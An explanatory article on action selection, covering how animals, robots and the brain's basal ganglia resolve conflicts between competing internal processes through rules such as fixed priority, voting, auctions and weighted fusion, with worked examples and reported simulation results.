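# How a system decides which of its competing internal processes controls a single output

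## The problem of many processes and one output

Action selection is the problem of deciding what a system does next when several of its parts would produce different actions and it can perform only one at a time. The problem arises for an animal with one body, a robot with one set of wheels, and a team of programs that share one file. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* (Prescott, 2007) defines the task as resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives.

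Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as a large collection of simple parts. Its section *3.1 CONFLICT* uses the example of a child who is building a tower of blocks while hungry and a little tired. Building, eating and sleeping all need the same body, so Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Within Play, blocks also compete with dolls and toy animals. Some procedure determines which of these controls the child's hands, and for how long. Depending on the procedure, the child might finish the tower and go hungry, or run to the kitchen after every second block.

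### Terms and origins

A process is one internal part that can propose or perform actions on its own. The output channel is the single thing that all the processes need in order to act, and it can carry only one action at a time. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, uses an older name for it, the "behavioural final common path". The arbitration rule is the procedure that turns the processes' proposals into the one action that the system performs, and the arbiter is the component that applies this rule. The composite agent is the whole system, described by the behaviour that comes out of the channel. (Minsky calls the parts themselves agents, which is why a separate word for them is useful.)

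A system can have an arbitration rule without a separate arbiter. According to Prescott, the jellyfish *Aurelia aurita* has one nerve net that drives the swimming beat of its bell and another that coordinates feeding. The arbitration rule is built into the wiring between them. The nets meet in eight small clusters of neurons, where activity in the feeding net can inhibit the beat or, in some cases, quicken it. Scheutz and Andronache's *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems* also defines behaviour selection without mentioning a chooser, as one set of components losing control of the effectors (the motors or muscles) and another set gaining it.

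The question came out of ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen proposed a hierarchy of instincts whose centres suppress their neighbours on the same level, and Konrad Lorenz compared the urge behind each behaviour to water collecting in a tank. Internal causes fill the tank, an outside stimulus pulls on the valve like a weight, and the behaviour starts when the valve opens. Minsky met the problem in engineering. In Edge's *SMART MACHINES*, he recalls how hard it was to get separate programs to work together when he and Seymour Papert started to build a vision-guided robot in the 1960s. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and other roboticists built controllers out of processes that each had their own sensing and issued their own motor commands, so conflicts over the wheels became a practical problem. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) modelled the choice as emerging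 from modules that excite and inhibit one another.

### Selection, fusion and six families of rule

Arbitration comes in two broad forms. In selection, one process alone controls the output. In fusion, the rule combines the proposals, so the resulting action may not be any process's first choice. Tyrrell illustrates the difference with a meeting of ministers. Under selection, the prime minister hears everyone, decides which department has the most at stake and adopts the policy that suits that department best. Under fusion, the prime minister asks each minister how good or bad every policy would be and picks the policy with the best overall balance.

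The simplest rule is fixed priority. A designer ranks the processes once, and the highest-ranked process that has something to do controls the output. Subsumption, Brooks's layered robot design, uses this rule. In a vote, each process supports one or more actions, and the action with the most support wins. Rosenblatt's robot architecture *DAMN* (1997) lets every process vote on every possible action. In an auction, each process submits a numerical bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder controls the output. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the runner-up's bid.

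A lock is a token that a process must hold to use the resource, and only one process can hold it at a time. The first process to take it keeps the resource until it releases the lock. If two processes each wait for a lock the other holds, they will wait forever, which is called deadlock. A learned router is a component that learns from experience which process to put in charge in each situation. In a weighted sum, each process gives a value to every action. The arbiter multiplies each value by the weight of the process that gave it, adds up the results for each action, and performs the action with the largest total.

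Priorities, auctions, locks and routers that pick a single process are forms of selection, while a weighted sum is a form of fusion. Voting is fusion if processes can score every action, since a compromise can win, but it is selection if only first choices are counted, since the winner is always some process's favourite. Kaminka adds in *Behavior Selection*, a set of lecture notes, that a selection rule must settle both how a process gets the channel and how it loses it. Designers easily neglect the second, which causes much of the trouble described below.

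### The same values under four rules

Suppose four processes share the steering of a small robot. Each process scores every possible action, giving higher scores to actions that are better for its own job.

| Process | Left | Right | Stop | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |

If a fixed priority order puts A first, the robot turns left. An auction in which each process bids the value of its favourite action sends it right, since B's bid of 9 beats the others' 5, 3 and 3. A plurality vote makes it stop, because C and D both vote to stop, while left and right get one vote each. An unweighted sum of the processes' values for each action sends it straight on, which is every process's second choice, with 15 points against 9 for the runner-up.

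A lock would produce left, right or stop, depending on which process acquired it first, and so would a learned router, depending on its training. A rule that picks one process and then performs that process's preferred action can never produce straight. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) repeat this objection in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that selection misses actions that would be agreeable to all the modules and so tends to give worse behaviour overall.

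Someone who watched only the wheels would describe four different robots, although all four run the same processes. The composite agent's behavior depends as much on the arbitration rule as on the processes.

Whether straight is the better action depends on facts that the table leaves out. Scheutz and Andronache sketch an agent that can move down or left, but obstacles block the diagonal that blends the two. They also sketch an agent that can reach its goal only by the diagonal. A sum over a list of actions at least picks an action from the list. Averaging the commands themselves is riskier, because if one process steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average command leads straight into the tree.

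### What makes a rule good or bad

Tyrrell simulated a world in which an animal has to eat, drink, groom, avoid predators, get home by nightfall and mate, and tested several mechanisms from ethology and robotics there. Their failures led to a list of fourteen requirements. Several of these matter for arbitration in general, and the simulation shows why they are hard to satisfy together.

Suppose an animal equally short of food and water stands between the two. If the strength of each drive depends only on the shortage, the animal takes a bite, becomes more thirsty than hungry, walks to the water, takes a sip and turns back. This is dithering, in which a system switches between goals or stands still between them, and so reaches none. Lorenz described a standstill in geese. A goose that wants grain from a human hand but does not quite dare to take it stretches its neck forward and pulls it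 back at once, and the neck trembles, probably because opposing muscles contract together. Minsky proposed a remedy for long conflicts, which the *Glossary of Terms* for his book lists as the principle of non-compromise. The longer the parts under one agent conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals, until something else takes over.

Tyrrell's remedy for the hungry and thirsty animal was to let the drive depend on what is available as well as on what is lacking. For water, leaving aside a small bonus for poor health and an upper limit, the formula became

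strength = 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × stimulus),

where the stimulus is high when the animal perceives or remembers a good source of water. Simply adding deficit and stimulus would send a fully watered animal to drink. Simply multiplying them would leave an animal that was dying of thirst, with no water in sight, without any urge to look for some.

In an invented example, both deficits are 0.5, food is underfoot (stimulus 1) and water is some way off (stimulus 0.3). If the formula for food has the same form, then without the common factor of 0.95, hunger is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and thirst is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. If thirst stays at 0.65, the animal keeps eating until its food deficit has fallen to 0.325, when hunger is also 0.65. This is called persistence, which means continuing an activity for a while after another need has become larger, because switching takes time.

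The stimulus term also produces opportunism, a small detour from the current goal that serves another goal on the way. Before Tyrrell added it, the simulated animal walked over good food and water unless it was already seeking them. Suppose the animal is heading for distant food, with a food deficit of 0.6 and a stimulus of 0.2, which gives 0.72. It passes a pool with a water deficit of 0.4 and a stimulus of 1, which gives 0.8, so it stops, drinks until the water deficit is below 0.36, and walks on. If a designer makes the animal more persistent by adding 0.1 to whatever goal it is pursuing, food rises to 0.82 and the animal walks past the pool. Any bonus that keeps an animal from switching between two nearly equal needs also sets a minimum size for the opportunities it will take, which a designer can adjust but not remove.

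Starvation occurs when a process never gets the channel even though it keeps competing for it. The ethologist David McFarland suspected that grooming and other low-priority activities would never win a plain contest of drives. They did win in Tyrrell's simulation, but only because he had adjusted the formulas by hand until each activity came up about as often as it should. In Lorenz's tank model, an unserved urge keeps rising until it wins, which in principle guards against starvation. In the first trial, however, the urge to mate rose so far during long spells without a partner that it overrode flight from predators. The food tank also emptied at the first mouthful, which brought the dithering back. The mechanism still did badly after Tyrrell capped the tanks and let them drain gradually, because their levels drifted away from the animal's actual needs.

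Speed matters because the world can change while the arbiter computes. With a fixed priority, the arbiter can stop at the first process that has something to do, but to compute the sum in the table it needs all sixteen numbers.

A rule should also tolerate a process that is faulty or exaggerates its values. Suppose an error multiplies all of B's values by k. Right then totals 9k and straight 7k + 8, so the sum switches to right once k exceeds 4, even though B has no new information about the road. A smaller error can change the auction, which C wins with stop once its values slightly more than triple. Scaling the values does not affect priority or plurality, but duplicating a process can change a vote, and two duplicates of A would make left win.

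Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of exaggerated rewards on a simulated rabbit with two learning modules, one for finding food and one for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, a rabbit that summed the modules' values settled at a lower score. A rabbit with a learned router, trained on a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success, showed no loss. However, someone has to write that separate reward, and a poor one would misdirect the rabbit. Gupta and colleagues also sum the modules' values, but they train an arbiter to set each module's weight for each situation. This method also handles mismatched reward scales, and it still allows compromises between modules.

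Exaggeration can be accidental, because two programmers who write modules separately will rarely use the same scale. A rule that depends on scale therefore needs retuning whenever somebody adds a process. Ordered lists have a similar problem. Kaminka warns that the order is critical and very hard to get right as the system grows. Prescott suggests that a specialised arbiter might help, because designers could add, delete or change processes with less worry about side effects across the whole system.

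There is a proof that no rule can have everything. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties, following earlier work by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that builds on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections:

- The rule works for any set of processes.
- If all the processes prefer the same action, the rule chooses it.
- The availability of a third action does not affect how the rule ranks two others.
- Rescaling one process's values changes nothing.
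- No process gets its way every time.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. Each of the robot's four rules lacks at least one. Priority makes A a dictator whenever A has a preference. The auction and the sum depend on scale. Plurality depends on which actions are available. Stop leads straight by two votes to none, but if left and right become unavailable, A and B both switch to straight, and the two actions tie at two votes each.

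The practical effect of such defects is less clear. Tyrrell scored each mechanism by how many times the simulated animal mated in its life, over 6,600 runs in four versions of the world. A fusion network that Tyrrell had extended from a robot design by Rosenblatt and Payton averaged 8.31. A contest of drives averaged 6.23, and a hierarchy that picks one winner at every level averaged 6.11. Lorenz's tanks averaged 2.71 and Maes's network 0.25. Tyrrell recommended fusion based on these results.

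Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* then tested a selection mechanism in the same simulation. The mechanism ranks activities by priority, attends to one at a time and allows urgent interruptions. It beat the fusion network in three of the four worlds, by 9.12 to 8.09 in the standard one, and lost in the fourth by 11.23 to 13.38. Bryson had a known score to beat and picked the best thresholds from 4,400 trial runs, so the narrow wins are weak evidence that selection is superior, but they weaken the case that fusion is near-optimal. When Bryson made food scarce, the gap in the standard world widened to 8.17 against 4.77. The selector also had fewer parameters to set, with 26 thresholds compared with the fusion network's 264 weights.

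## Fixed priority and voting in mobile robots

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers divided a robot's control program into sensing, planning and execution, as Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). Sensor readings went into a model of the world, a planner worked out what to do, and an executor drove the motors. The robot could do nothing until every stage worked. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks divided the program by task instead. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

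### How subsumption works

The designer of a subsumption robot builds layer 0 first, tests it until it works, and never changes it again. Layer 1 is a second set of small programs that can read data from layer 0 and replace some of that data with its own. Layer 2 does the same to the layers below it. All the layers run at once, with no shared memory or central controller. The programs pass short messages along fixed connections that Brooks calls wires.

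A higher layer can interfere in two ways. Suppression replaces a program's usual input with a message from the higher layer for a set time after that message arrives. Inhibition blocks a program's output messages for a set time without replacing them.

Layer 0 in Brooks's robot keeps the robot away from objects. It measures distances with twelve sonar sensors, treats each detected object as a force that pushes the robot away, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a program called Runaway sends the wheels a command to turn and move away. Another program, Collide, stops the robot if something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways.

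Layer 1 picks a new heading about every ten seconds. A program called Avoid treats this heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes that layer 0 calculated. Avoid then sends the resulting direction to the wheels, suppressing Runaway's command. Layer 2 waits until the robot has been idle for a few seconds, inhibits the wandering, looks for a clear corridor, and sends Avoid headings that lead along it. With all three layers running, the robot detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination.

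Higher layers override lower ones, so layer 1's commands replace Runaway's. The robot still steers clear of furniture because Avoid, in layer 1, includes the pushes from obstacles in its own sum. Without them, the robot would head straight for the furniture until Collide stopped it. The standard example of selection by priority therefore also uses a small amount of fusion.

### What fixed priority gains and costs

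A higher layer takes control only when it sends a message, so a slow layer does not hold up the others. While layer 2 processes its sensor data, layers 0 and 1 can keep the robot from hitting obstacles. Brooks reports several hours of running without a collision, but adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He demonstrated one robot and did not compare it with a rival design.

A fixed order is also easy to predict. O'Reilly (2005), in *Control Arbitration*, a set of MIT lecture slides, cites the roboticist Joseph Jones's view that a fixed order is almost always enough if the designer has divided the problem well. When priorities vary, a reader can no longer tell from the code which process will win, and the order may keep cycling.

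The timers are harder to get right, and O'Reilly notes that designers tune them by experiment. If a suppression ends too soon, the lower layer regains control of the wheels between two messages from the higher one, and the robot alternates between them. If it lasts too long, the robot keeps following an outdated command. A timer can also restart a stalled robot. Brooks's robot stopped when a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. After a few idle seconds, layer 2 started a new search and chose another corridor.

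A fixed priority order does not prevent starvation of lower-priority processes. If wandering outranks recharging and always outputs a heading, the robot wanders until its battery is flat. The designer has to specify a condition under which the higher-priority process stops producing output.

Whoever adds a layer also has to know how the old ones work. To write Avoid, Brooks had to know that layer 0 calculated a total force, which wire carried it, and where to suppress Runaway. But a new layer can read only what the existing programs send over the wires. Rosenblatt and Payton (1989) objected to this in *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control*, because it makes the information inside a behaviour inaccessible. Kaminka gives the example of an obstacle avoider that could accept any heading between 20 and 160 degrees but sends only the best one. If a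 higher layer overrides that command, the robot loses the rest of the range, including any heading that would have suited both layers.

### Voting on every steering command

Rosenblatt's *DAMN* architecture, which steered experimental vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, keeps each process's second choices. Each process votes on every candidate steering arc, from a hard left turn to a hard right turn, with a value between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). The obstacle avoider votes against every arc that would hit an obstacle, most strongly when the obstacle is close, and mildly against near misses.

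The arbiter takes the weighted sum of the votes for each arc, smooths the totals and picks the arc with the highest total. It then fits a curve through the totals for that arc and its two neighbours, so the final command can lie slightly to one side of the winning arc, which keeps the steering from jumping. The arbiter uses the latest votes from each process, so the processes can run at different speeds. For example, an obstacle avoider may vote ten times a second and a route planner once every ten seconds.

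Votes of this kind can steer a vehicle around a tree that it would hit if the commands were averaged. In this invented example, the tree is straight ahead, and processes A and B have equal weights and would both steer around it.

| Process | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
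| Weighted total | 0.75 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Process A prefers hard left and process B prefers hard right, so averaging their commands would send the vehicle straight ahead. Under voting, straight ahead gets the lowest total and the vehicle turns hard right.

The vote succeeds because both processes vote against the middle command. But some processes produce only one preferred command, which DAMN turns into votes by centring a bell curve on it. If two such curves have the same height and width, and their peaks are no more than two standard deviations apart, their sum has a single peak halfway between them. The vehicle then takes the average of the two commands, unless another process, such as the obstacle avoider, votes against it.

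The totals for hard left and hard right are close, so the vehicle could dither between them. A small change in the sensor readings could raise hard left to 0.81 and lower hard right to 0.79, and the vehicle would swing back across the tree. DAMN has a process called Maintain Turn that votes against reversing the current turn. If Maintain Turn has a weight of 0.1, A and B have 0.45 each, and Maintain Turn votes −1 on hard left, the totals become 0.63 for hard left and 0.71 for hard right, so the vehicle keeps turning right.

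A separate arbiter sets the speed by a different rule. Each speed process submits the highest speed it allows, and the vehicle drives at the lowest of these, so one process can limit the speed even if all the others allow a higher one.

Steering has no such veto, so the weights affect the result. The user sets them, and the arbiter scales them to add up to 1. A program called the mode manager can change them during a mission, or switch a process off by setting its weight to zero. Vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 for the obstacle avoider and 0.25 for the goal seeker, and also with 0.9 and 0.1. Both settings favour the obstacle avoider by at least three to one, so they are only weak evidence that the choice of weights makes little difference.

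Suppose the obstacle avoider votes −1 for straight and 0.5 for soft left, while the goal seeker votes +1 for straight and 0.5 for soft left. If the obstacle avoider has weight w and the goal seeker has weight 1 − w, straight totals 1 − 2w and soft left totals 0.5, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle when w is below 0.25. A designer can add a process to DAMN without rewriting the others, but each addition lowers their weights because the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If two processes have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, adding a third with a weight of 1 halves both.

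### Tyrrell's and Bryson's results

Tyrrell compared selection and fusion directly in a simulated animal world, but left out subsumption. According to Bryson, Tyrrell considered subsumption too ill-defined to count as an architecture for action selection.

Tyrrell tested each mechanism in 6,600 runs, each with a new random layout. Three of the four worlds altered the animal's perception, navigation or movement. Tyrrell spent about the same time tuning each mechanism by hand, and fixed faults when the fix didn't change the mechanism's central idea.

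The comparison between the fusion network and the hierarchy that picks one winner at every level is the closest to a controlled one, because the hierarchy kept the network's lower connections and weights. The hierarchy's animal mated 2.2 fewer times per life on average, but the gap varied greatly between worlds. With altered perception, the hierarchy scored 3.48 and the network 3.61, while with altered movement they scored 7.79 and 13.38. The altered-movement world accounts for nearly two thirds of the total difference.

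Fusion also failed at first. When the network added up the preferences for each action, the animal spent its whole life moving, never ate, drank or mated, and scored zero. Too many processes favoured movement. Approaching visible food, heading for remembered food and exploring for food could all favour going west, so the sum counted the same hunger three times. Tyrrell changed the rule so that the strongest preference for an action and the strongest objection to it counted most, and further ones added little. The revised network also gave less weight to actions whose benefits were delayed or uncertain. Its final success is therefore evidence for a carefully designed form of fusion, but not for adding up votes in general.

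Bryson's controller is a list of activities in priority order: fleeing from predators, mating, going home in the evening, looking around, using food and other resources, exploring, and sleeping. The controller starts again from the top on every cycle, so a predator can interrupt any activity. After going home or looking around has run, the controller skips it for at least five cycles, which guards against starvation by giving activities further down the list a chance. A first version that only pursued mates lived less than half a day on average but scored slightly more than 2.

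The finished list beat the fusion network by a statistically significant margin in three of the four worlds. It lost clearly in the fourth, where movement was altered, so its overall lead across the four worlds was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, the list scored more than twice as much as the network in the world with poor navigation (10.79 against 4.56), but still lost in the world with altered movement (10.74 against 12.53).

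Tyrrell and Bryson disagree about the value of information that a controller could use but ignores. Tyrrell argues that shutting down all but one process discards preferences that might have pointed to a good compromise. Bryson accepts that loss, arguing that finding a good design is the main bottleneck, so a controller that uses less information is easier to get right. Bryson's last revision removed the only part of the list that looked for compromises.

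The scores support Bryson on one point, that the quality of a controller's design mattered at least as much as whether it used selection or fusion. In the standard world, Tyrrell's hierarchy scored 6.69 and Bryson's list scored 9.12, although both use selection. This difference of 2.43 is larger than the 1.40 between Tyrrell's hierarchy and the fusion network. The best evidence for Tyrrell comes from the world with altered movement, where fusion scored higher however much food was available.

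### Votes that depend on the environment

Ho, Avila-Garcia and Nehaniv, in *Assessing the Performance of Different Behavior Selection Architectures*, compared three rules in a virtual landscape with a desert, an oasis, a river, mountains and two seasons. An agent died if its energy, moisture, glucose or temperature left the safe range. Under the threshold rule, an agent that came across a resource began to consume it if the matching level was below a fixed point, and continued until that level was full. Under winner-take-all, the strongest need chose the behaviour. Under voting, each behaviour's score was the sum of the needs it served, each multiplied by how fast the behaviour satisfied it.

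Apples reduced both hunger and thirst, mushrooms only hunger, and water only thirst. If thirst and hunger are both 0.5 and water has a rate of 1, drinking scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An apple with rate r scores r × (0.5 + 0.5) = r, so the agent prefers the apple to water whenever r is above 0.5. If thirst is 0.7 and hunger is 0.3, r must be above 0.7. A small change in how nourishing apples are can therefore change what the agent eats for most of its life.

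Ho and colleagues ran each rule ten times at each of four apple rates. At a rate of 1, the voting agent looked for apples and ignored water and mushrooms. At 1/2, it ignored apples. At 4/7, it used all three and lived almost as long as the agents using the other two rules. At 2/3, it behaved roughly as it had at 1/2, which is hard to explain because an apple is worth more at 2/3 than at 4/7. Ten runs per setting are too few to rely on the exact numbers, but the voting agent was clearly more sensitive to the environment than the others.

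The threshold and winner-take-all agents lived about equally long. The threshold agent kept its levels higher on average because it filled up at every stop, while the winner-take-all agent kept them more even. Another fault, shared by winner-take-all and voting, was that agents tended to stay at the river or the lake drinking, even when they could have moved on to another area.

### Robots today

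These experiments date from 1986 to 2005. Many robot programmers now write priorities as a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the robot checks from the top many times a second. Nav2, a widely used navigation package for the robot software ROS 2, uses a behaviour tree to coordinate planning, driving and recovery. Each action returns success, failure or "still running". A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, and a sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails or is still running.

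A delivery robot might have a fallback node with three branches: recharge if the battery is low, deliver a parcel if one is waiting, and otherwise wander. If the battery runs low during a delivery and the node rechecks its conditions from the start, the recharging branch takes over at the next check. This is fixed priority with the order written in one place, and it closely resembles Bryson's list. A programmer can insert a branch without finding the right wire inside an older layer, but still has to decide where in the order it belongs.

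Designers can also combine a fixed priority with learning by letting a learned controller drive and having a simple safety check replace any command that would cause a collision. *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) instead uses learning to blend the commands of two controllers. One follows a planned path, and the other steers towards gaps between obstacles detected with a laser scanner. A network trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend, and the system adds safety measures to the result.

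The blend operates on the commands themselves, so it could bring back the problem of the tree. If one controller steers 20 degrees left and the other 20 degrees right, an equal linear blend goes straight ahead, while a blend of 0.9 to 0.1 turns 16 degrees to one side. The network has to learn to give one controller most of the weight in such cases. However, the designers can use two existing controllers unchanged, and neither has to score every possible command.

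Under fixed priority, a robot does one thing at a time and switches abruptly when something more important comes up. An engineer can usually name the process behind each movement, and O'Reilly suggests a debugging tool that plays a different tone for each active behaviour. A robot that uses voting adjusts its route to suit several goals at once. It may make a turn that no process ranked first, so the engineer has to look at the whole table of votes to explain it.

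## The basal ganglia as the brain's selector of actions

An animal's brain systems for feeding, drinking and escape compete for control of its muscles, much as a robot's processes compete for control of its wheels. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, proposed that vertebrates resolve these conflicts with a central switch, the basal ganglia. These are connected clusters of neurons, called nuclei, deep in the brain.

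On this hypothesis, each system sends the switch a request whose strength reflects how urgent its action is. Redgrave and colleagues call this strength salience. Salience depends on both need and opportunity, like the drives in Tyrrell's simulation, and the system with the strongest request controls the muscles. Priorities can therefore change from moment to moment, unlike those in Brooks's robot, whose layers are fixed. The hypothesis also allows for other selectors. Many parts of the brain probably settle local conflicts themselves, while the central switch handles conflicts between systems that lie far apart.

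### The wiring argument

A brain could select an action without a central switch if every competitor inhibited every other. As one became more active, it would weaken its rivals, they would inhibit it less, and soon only one would remain active. With n competitors, this takes n(n − 1) connections. A central switch needs one connection from each competitor and one back to each, or 2n in total.

| Competitors | Connections with mutual inhibition | Connections with a central switch | Cost of adding one more competitor |
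|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 against 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 against 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 against 2 |

Prescott suggests that the need to limit this wiring as brains grew may have forced vertebrates to evolve central selectors. The count of connections leaves out those inside the selector, which still has to compare all the requests. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia use mutual inhibition internally, where distances are short, so a central selector mainly saves long connections.

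This argument gives a reason for a brain to have a central switch, but the case that the basal ganglia are that switch is anatomical. The basal ganglia receive input from almost the entire cortex and send output to many motor centres. The circuit is also very old. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, describe it as virtually identical in mammals and lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage separated from ours about 500 million years ago.

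### How the circuit releases an action

Neurons in the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly, about 60 times a second in primates, and inhibit the brain's motor centres. While this inhibition lasts, a command that reaches a motor centre has little effect.

Each competing system sends its command directly to the motor centre and a copy to the striatum, the largest input nucleus of the basal ganglia. Striatal neurons are silent at rest and respond only to strong input. If the signal is strong enough, they inhibit the output neurons that were holding back that action. This removal of inhibition, called disinhibition, frees the motor centre to carry out the command.

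A channel is the set of neurons that handles one action. The subthalamic nucleus, a second input nucleus, excites output neurons in every channel. This strengthens the inhibition of every action, so an action can proceed only if its channel gets strong enough input from the striatum.

Animal experiments support the idea of disinhibition. Redgrave and colleagues describe rats in which a drug had silenced part of an output nucleus. The rats could not help turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and bit it if they could. Frost-Nylén and colleagues cite an experiment in which activating striatal neurons in the region that controls the tongue made mice lick.

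The basal ganglia seem to have a separate switch for each output channel. With a single switch for the whole body, it would be impossible to walk and chew at the same time. According to Frost-Nylén and colleagues, the striatum has separate modules for the forelimbs, hindlimbs, trunk and face. Inhibition between its main neurons reaches only about 0.15 millimetres, far enough for competition within a module but not between distant modules. Redgrave and colleagues add that copies of the same circuit could choose between broader goals at a higher level.

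### Feeding against escape

In 2001, Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the hypothesis into a mathematical model. The model selects the channel where focused inhibition from the striatum most outweighs diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, as Humphries and Gurney explain in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Feeding and escape each have an output neuron whose activity is 1 at rest and cannot fall below 0:

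activity = 1 + 2 × (sum of both requests) − 5 × (the channel's own request).

An activity of 0 opens the channel's gate fully, and an activity of 1 or more closes it.

| Feeding request | Escape request | Feeding gate | Escape gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% open | closed |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | closed | 100% open |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 75% open | 25% open |

In the first row, the animal eats, and the weaker escape command does not affect its movements. In the second row, a predator has appeared. The larger total request excites both output neurons more, which closes the feeding gate, while the stronger escape request opens the escape gate. Without the subthalamic excitation, both gates would be open in both rows. Redgrave and colleagues also cite evidence that the subthalamic signal reaches the output nuclei slightly before the striatal one, so it could stop the old action before the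 new one starts.

The third row shows distortion, in which a losing process affects the winner's movement. If feeding calls for 20 centimetres a second forwards and escape for 20 backwards, the animal moves forwards at only 10. The model reduces distortion through feedback, in which opening a gate strengthens the winner's request through a loop back to the cortex. If feedback adds 0.1 to feeding's request, the feeding gate opens fully and the escape gate is only 5% open. The added 0.1 also acts as a persistence bonus that helps prevent dithering.

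The simplified version fails when more requests compete. A third request of 0.4 in the first row would raise the total excitation and leave the feeding gate only 20% open. In the full model, another nucleus, the globus pallidus, prevents this by inhibiting the subthalamic nucleus more strongly as subthalamic activity rises. Humphries and Gurney add that the same circuit could carry out a statistical test of whether there is enough evidence to stop.

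### A robot with adjustable dopamine

Dopamine, a chemical messenger, affects this balance by exciting one of the striatum's two main types of output neuron and inhibiting the other. The two types occur in roughly equal numbers. Neurons of the direct pathway, which dopamine excites, inhibit the output nuclei and so release movement. Neurons of the indirect pathway, which dopamine inhibits, act through other nuclei to increase the inhibition of movement.

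In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) varied this effect with a number λ, multiplying the input to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and the input to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ. They first simulated 500,000 competitions between two requests of varying strength. With λ below 0.01, the model selected nothing. From 0.04 to 0.15, it usually opened gates only partway. Clean selection, with one gate open and the rest closed, was most common at about 0.22. From 0.25 upwards, the model sometimes opened two gates fully. Two strong, nearly equal requests did not produce clean selection at any dopamine level.

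The team then used the model to control a small wheeled robot with a gripper. The robot behaved like a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. It had five processes: finding a wall, following it, looking for food (small cylinders), picking up a cylinder, and putting it down in a lit corner. Its simulated fear fell over time and its simulated hunger rose. About seven times a second, the model set a gate for each process, multiplied that process's motor command by its gate, and added the results. A trial counted as a success if the robot first found and followed a wall and later carried a cylinder to a corner.

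The researchers ran five two-minute trials at each of 18 dopamine levels (λ). With λ between 0.20 and 0.28, selection was clean at 89–95% of time steps, and all 30 trials succeeded. With λ at 0.12 or below, every trial failed. The robot moved slowly, and at 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial despite having reason to move. At 0.12 it often failed to raise its gripper arm after reaching for a cylinder, then detected the arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until time ran out.

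At high levels, commands from losing processes leaked into the winner's movements. The robot almost never opened two gates fully, because it rarely had two very strong requests at once. With λ at 0.40 and 0.43, more than half of the trials failed, usually because the robot could not grasp a cylinder. At 0.46, all five trials failed.

To isolate the effect of the leak, the researchers repeated the 90 trials with a rule that fully opened the winner's gate and closed the others. At 0.40 and 0.43, successful robots with leaky gates went through an average of 21.3 bouts of behaviour to complete one round of wall-following and foraging. Robots with the strict rule needed 9.2, and the minimum was 7. The leaky robots switched more often because a small amount of unintended fusion between commands pushed them away from the wall they were following. Once their sensors lost the wall, the request to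 follow it dropped sharply and another process took over.

### Comparison with Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine die. Patients move slowly, make smaller movements and have trouble starting to move, much like the robot at low λ. Strong stimuli partly overcome the effects of low dopamine in animals, and stronger requests also helped the robot. At λ = 0.15, robots that succeeded had taken an average of 67 seconds to find their first cylinder, compared with 52 seconds for those that failed. The longer search had increased their hunger, which strengthened the request to pick up the cylinder.

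The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The designers built dopamine's opposite effects on the two pathways into the model and made partly open gates slow the motors, so slower movement at low dopamine follows almost directly from their choices. The model also does not explain the tremor and rigidity of Parkinson's disease. The increased switching at high dopamine is more informative, because it depended on how the robot's movements changed what it sensed, and the simulation without a robot had not predicted it.

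### When both pathways are active

*Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* cites recordings in which the direct and indirect pathways both become active at the start of an action sequence, then largely separate in their activity as it continues. If the direct pathway simply started movements and the indirect pathway stopped them, the two should take turns instead. A selection account can explain the joint activity if the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway holds back its competitors.

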